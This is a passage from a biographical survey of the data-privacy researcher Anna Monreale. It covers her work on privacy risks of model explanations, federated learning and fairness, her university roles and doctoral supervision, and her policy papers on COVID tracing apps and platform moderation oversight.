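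How much an attacker gains is less certain. An attack that labeled every record a training record would have perfect recall, so its precision, the share of those labels that are correct, also matters. For the random forest on the income data, precision was 0.77 for the black box and 0.79 for the global tree. The attack on the tree found twice as many training records, with about the same share of false alarms. But if about three quarters of the tested records were training records, a precision of 0.79 would be little better than guessing, and the published results don't establish that proportion.

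Naretto and colleagues also found that the privacy risk from local explanations grew as they increased the number of explained records from 40 to about 80, then levelled off up to 120. A bank might therefore reveal little through one explanation but considerably more through many. However, the attack assumes access to LORE's trees, and a customer normally needs only the rule.

Explanations can also help protect privacy. In *Explainable AI methods and their interplay with privacy protection*, Naretto describes EXPERT, a system that predicts a person's privacy risk from movement data, as Pellungrini's models do. EXPERT also shows on a map which places contribute to the risk, so the person can see what to withhold.

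### Federated learning and fairness

Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti ended their study with a plan to examine explanations protected by differential privacy, which Monreale had already applied to traffic monitoring. She pursued the idea in federated learning, where participants such as hospitals or phones train a shared model without handing over their data. *Privacy, explanations, and fairness in Federated Learning* (Naretto, 2025) describes an arrangement in which each participant trains a model on its own records. A server combines the models, sometimes through intermediate stages, and sends the result back for another round of training.

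This makes explanation harder, because the usual methods need data in one place. *Differentially Private FastSHAP for Federated Learning Model Explainability* (Bonsignori, Corbucci and colleagues, 2025) adapts FastSHAP, a faster form of SHAP that trains a second model to estimate each feature's contribution. The adapted version, FastSHAP++, adds differential privacy and keeps sensitive information with the participants. Monreale co-authored the paper and was the doctoral tutor of its first author, Valerio Bonsignori.

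The researchers tested FastSHAP++ on three datasets against an explainer with access to all the participants' training data, and varied the strength of the privacy protection to see how it affected the explanations. FastSHAP++ outputs feature contributions rather than a decision tree, so it does not directly fix the global trees that leaked the most in the REVEAL study.

Rules may still be useful in federated learning. Naretto, Sánchez and colleagues, including Monreale, developed a way to build global rules from local ones in this setting. Bonsignori and Naretto continued the work on SHAP without her in *Interpreting Federated Learning by Aggregating SHAP Explanations* (2026), which included tests on networks of many separate devices.

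A model can protect its training data and still treat groups of people unequally. Corbucci, Heikkilä, Monreale and colleagues (2024) addressed both problems in *PUFFLE*, a method for balancing privacy, accuracy and fairness in federated learning. It reduced unfairness by up to 75% and accuracy by at most 17%, while keeping a strict privacy guarantee. That loss of accuracy could be too great for a medical diagnosis, for example, so the people responsible for a model still have to choose the balance.

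In 2025, Monreale worked on explaining how software ranks job applicants. This work is linked to FINDHR, an EU project on discrimination in automated hiring that also helped fund the REVEAL study. A ranking is harder to explain than a refused loan because an applicant's place depends on everyone else who applied.

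## Teaching, university offices and public positions

Monreale began teaching privacy as a doctoral student, when she was the assistant on *Privacy and anonymity in data publishing and (mobility) data mining*, a short course that Giannotti, Pedreschi and Turini gave at the University of Pisa in June and July 2009. The six lectures started with data protection law and the foundations of data mining, then covered methods for anonymizing records and protecting people whose phones or cars reveal their movements. One lecture dealt with finding discrimination in records of past decisions, a subject the group returned to when it began work on explaining black-box models.

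Her University of Pisa staff page lists six current courses and modules.

| Course or module | Programme |
|---|---|
| Data Mining | Master's degree in computer science |
| Laboratory of Data Science | Master's degree in data science and business informatics |
| Economic, Legal, Management and Social Aspects of Digital Health | Master's degree in informatics for digital health |
| Data Analytics for Digital Health (shared teaching) | Master's degree in informatics for digital health |
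| Privacy in Healthcare | Master's degrees in nursing and midwifery and in rehabilitation sciences |
| Global Health, module on legal and economic factors (shared teaching) | Cross-disciplinary course |

Four of the six concern health. This is probably recent, since neither her CV nor the university's biography mentions teaching in the field. The privacy module is for people who will handle patients' records rather than design software. Earlier, she taught databases to digital humanities undergraduates, and databases and business intelligence to innovation management students.

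### Master programmes and the national PhD

Monreale was vice-director of the master in Big Data Analytics and Social Mining from 2014, then its director from 2019 to November 2022. She also taught databases and big data ethics on the programme. In Italy a "master" is a vocational postgraduate course, separate from the two-year master's degree. The University of Pisa and CNR promote this one with three other Tuscan institutions: the Scuola Normale Superiore, the Sant'Anna School and IMT Lucca.

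In the month she stepped down as director, she became the rector's delegate for all the university's master programmes and for continuing education. A rector's delegate looks after one area on the rector's behalf. The work is probably more about policy and coordination than about running courses, because the rector still issues the formal notices, such as the one on master programmes for 2025/26, and the university has an administrative office for the same area.

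Her other main office is vice-coordinator of the National PhD in Artificial Intelligence for Society, which she has held since December 2021. Italy has five national doctorates in AI, each with its own field and lead university. Pisa leads the one on society, and the others cover health, agriculture and the environment, security, and industry, according to the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies' *National PhD in Artificial Intelligence*. The Pisa programme began in the academic year 2021/22. Its first nine graduates received their doctorates in February 2025, when 18 other universities and three research institutes were taking part, according to the Italian news agency ANSA (2025).

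The vice-coordinator stands in for the coordinator, who heads a board of more than 90 academics. Monreale has served under two coordinators, both co-authors of LORE. Pedreschi was coordinator when the university invited applications in 2024 (University of Pisa, 2024), and Ruggieri is coordinator now.

The University of Pisa's 2026/27 call for its *PhD Programme in Artificial Intelligence (National PhD Programme)* offers 37 places, 36 with grants. Graduates in any subject can apply, but the funding institution has chosen the topic for nearly all the grants. One topic, at ISTI-CNR, is when AI agents should defer instead of deciding for themselves. Another, at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, is how public bodies and companies can put the EU's AI Act into practice.

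The website of the National Ph.D. in Artificial Intelligence for Society listed Monreale as vice-coordinator in late August 2026, and the University of Pisa listed her as rector's delegate a few days later. She very probably still holds both offices in December 2026.

In 2020 she became deputy director of the university's interdepartmental centre for law and frontier technologies (*Diritto e Tecnologie di Frontiera*), a third post that has almost certainly ended. Her CV lists it among past positions without an end date, and the University of Pisa dates it to 2020–2022.

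### Doctoral supervision

According to her February 2025 CV, Monreale had advised more than 40 bachelor's and master's theses and was supervising ten doctoral candidates in computer science, data science and AI.

Pellungrini's 2020 thesis, with Monreale as tutor and Pedreschi as supervisor, is close to Monreale's own research. He tested his predictions of privacy risk on movement, shopping and social network data. He also proposed a model of how an attacker behaves that accounts for the natural constraints on where people can go. Monreale and Pellungrini published a paper on the subject in 2022 with Pappalardo and Filippo Simini.

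Costanza Alfieri's thesis, from the national PhD, is much further from data mining. Paola Inverardi of the Gran Sasso Science Institute was the tutor and Monreale the supervisor. *Ethics and Privacy in the Age of AI* (Alfieri, 2025) starts from the imbalance of power between technology companies and their users. Alfieri designed two questionnaires, one from moral psychology and one from moral philosophy, to find out a person's ethical preferences. The answers are meant for Exosoul, a "software exoskeleton" that would apply those preferences whenever its owner uses a digital service.

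Alfieri also studied what people reveal about themselves on sites such as GitHub and Amazon, and designed tools to detect and clean up sensitive passages in text. The last part of the thesis proposes a way to judge whether a technology extends human abilities or replaces them, using Amazon's assistant Alexa as the test case.

### The European Open Science Cloud

From September 2015 to February 2017, Monreale belonged to the European Commission's high-level expert group on the European Open Science Cloud, a plan to connect Europe's stores of research data so that scientists can find and reuse one another's results across countries and disciplines. In its 2016 report, the group recommended building the cloud largely from existing infrastructure and training many more specialists to look after research data.

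Since December 2021 she has also represented the University of Pisa in the association that now develops the cloud. Open data can conflict with privacy, her research subject, when the data describe people. She and nine co-authors addressed this conflict in a paper on research ethics.

### Rules for research on people's data

*An ethico-legal framework for social data science* (Forgó, Hänold and colleagues, 2020) describes how SoBigData, a European platform for sharing data and analysis tools, tries to keep its users' work legal and ethical. The ten authors are lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists, and they regard the law as a minimum. Because research on society needs information about people, they think researchers should state openly what they want to achieve and why it justifies the data they use. Within legal limits, a good purpose can justify collecting far more data than a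 bad one.

Most of the platform's users are computer scientists with no legal training, so these principles were turned into practical aids. An online course covers ethics, the duties of whoever controls the data, and copyright. Short "ethics briefs" explain the dangers of particular kinds of data. The brief on GPS data includes the example of taxi records that, combined with other information, could show which passengers visited strip clubs.

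Researchers must also complete a data protection form and explain why they think they meet each requirement, because ticking boxes would make it too easy to decide hastily. A second document describes for the public what data a project uses, for what purpose and at what risk. PRUDEnce, the procedure Monreale helped to develop, measures the risk of re-identification.

SoBigData already had an ethics board, but its senior members had no time to look at individual projects. The platform therefore added an "operational" board of more available researchers, who review proposals and answer questions. This seems to be the paper's most useful idea for other institutions, since people are less likely to consult a slow ethics board.

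The main weakness is enforcement. SoBigData is an intermediary, so data owners decide who gets access and researchers decide how to use the data. The platform can exclude users, but that conflicts with its commitment to openness. Much of the data also comes from private companies with their own rules. Forgó and colleagues call their measures "more or less experimental" and expect court rulings to show whether the measures are adequate.

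### Who should hold location data in a pandemic?

Monreale co-wrote three other papers that argue for a policy or a way of designing technology. These too show what she was willing to support, but not how she would argue for it alone. The KDD Lab mentions that she was invited to a panel on AI but does not record what she said there. In her research and these papers, the AI risks she addresses are the exposure of personal data, discrimination, decisions that nobody can explain or check, and the power of the companies that control data and systems. The papers do not discuss catastrophic risks from AI, so they do not show her view on them.

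The earliest of the three is an appeal by 40 researchers, dated 14 April 2020, when many countries were planning apps to trace COVID-19 infections. In *Give more data, awareness and control to individual citizens*, Nanni, Andrienko and colleagues (2020) argued that people should record their own movements and decide whether to share them. The signatories included Giannotti, Pedreschi and many of Monreale's other regular co-authors, as well as the network scientist Albert-László Barabási and Alex Pentland of MIT.

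The leading European design, DP3T, recorded contacts but not places. Each phone stored anonymous codes from phones that stayed close to it for some time. When someone tested positive, the health authority would publish the codes of that person's phone, and every other phone would check its list for a match.

Nanni and colleagues supported this as a first step but thought it missed too much, because it could not warn people without the app, detect infection through surfaces in places such as supermarkets, or show where an outbreak was starting. They proposed that phones also store their owners' locations, separately from the contacts so that nobody could link the two. After a positive test, the owner could choose to send the authorities a list of places or municipalities visited. The phone could also contribute to a map of crowded areas without revealing any one person's route. The appeal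 cites the noise-adding method that Monreale and colleagues had published in 2013 as a way to do this.

The designers of contact-only apps considered location too sensitive and too hard to protect. Monreale's research partly supports them, since a few known places are often enough to identify someone. Sharing only coarse areas reduces this risk but makes outbreaks harder to locate. A map made from volunteers' data could also miss districts where few people take part. Infection through surfaces later turned out to be rare, which removed one reason for collecting locations.

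*Digital Ariadne* (2020), a tracing-app proposal from other researchers that same month, adopted the appeal's aim of giving citizens more data, awareness and control.

### Checking what platforms report

Monreale's work on content moderation concerns the power of large platforms over what people can publish. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires these platforms to explain their decisions. Since September 2023 they have had to send a "statement of reasons" to a public database each time they remove or restrict content. They must also publish summary reports at least once a year. In *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), Tessa, Amram, Monreale and Stefano Cresci of CNR argue that nobody can rely on this information without checking it.

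They point to contradictions that earlier studies found. For example, Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation in their summaries but no fully automated decisions in the database. Kaushal, Van De Kerkhof and colleagues analysed 131 million statements submitted in November 2023 and concluded in *Automated Transparency* (2024) that the database also leaves platforms a lot of discretion.

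Tessa and colleagues propose two checks. One compares a platform's summary report with the database. If the report gives the number of comments removed for hate speech in a period, software counts the matching statements and flags any difference. The other compares the database with the platform's own records. Software takes the moderated posts, uses AI to classify what was wrong with each, reconstructs the statement the platform should have filed and compares it with the one it filed.

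The platform wrote both published sources, so comparing them can only show whether they agree. A company that left the same removals out of both would pass. Comparing statements with internal records is a stronger test, but it depends on Article 40 of the act, which lets regulators and approved researchers request data. The authors note that request forms are hard to find, the criteria are restrictive and platforms answer slowly. AI classifiers also make mistakes, so some flagged differences would be errors by the checker. The authors describe both procedures but don't test either on a real platform.

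### Explaining human decisions to AI

Monreale had spent years studying how machines could explain their decisions to people. In *Talking Back* (2025), she and Alan Dix, Tommaso Turchi, Ben Wilson and Matt Roach asked what would happen if people also explained their decisions to machines.

A model normally learns from a person's decisions but not from the reasons behind them. If a recruiter marks a CV as a good fit for an academic job, for instance, the model has to infer the reasons. One proposal is that the recruiter could also state them, for example that the candidate has a doctorate and many publications. If the model is a decision tree, the training method could then make sure that the tree checks both before it classifies this candidate. The model's reasoning should then be closer to the recruiter's, and its explanations could use the recruiter's terms. Stated reasons may also expose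 a recruiter's prejudice before the model learns it.

Some systems already challenge a user who seems inconsistent by showing a very similar case that the user decided differently. Dix and colleagues would let the user answer, for example by pointing out that one feature is much larger in the new case. The system would then have to learn that distinction as well as the user's decision.

This is still a proposal. The first trial is planned for Query-by-Browsing, a 1994 database tool that uses the rows people select to work out what they want. The problem of experts giving conflicting reasons is still unsolved, although one suggestion is to group cases by the kind of reasoning behind them. People's stated reasons may also differ from their real ones, in which case the model would learn the stated ones.

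The paper itself raises two social objections. Hospital staff might spend a lot of time teaching a system that would be valuable to other hospitals, while the technology company that owns it decides who benefits. And an AI system that can argue about a particular case may become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.
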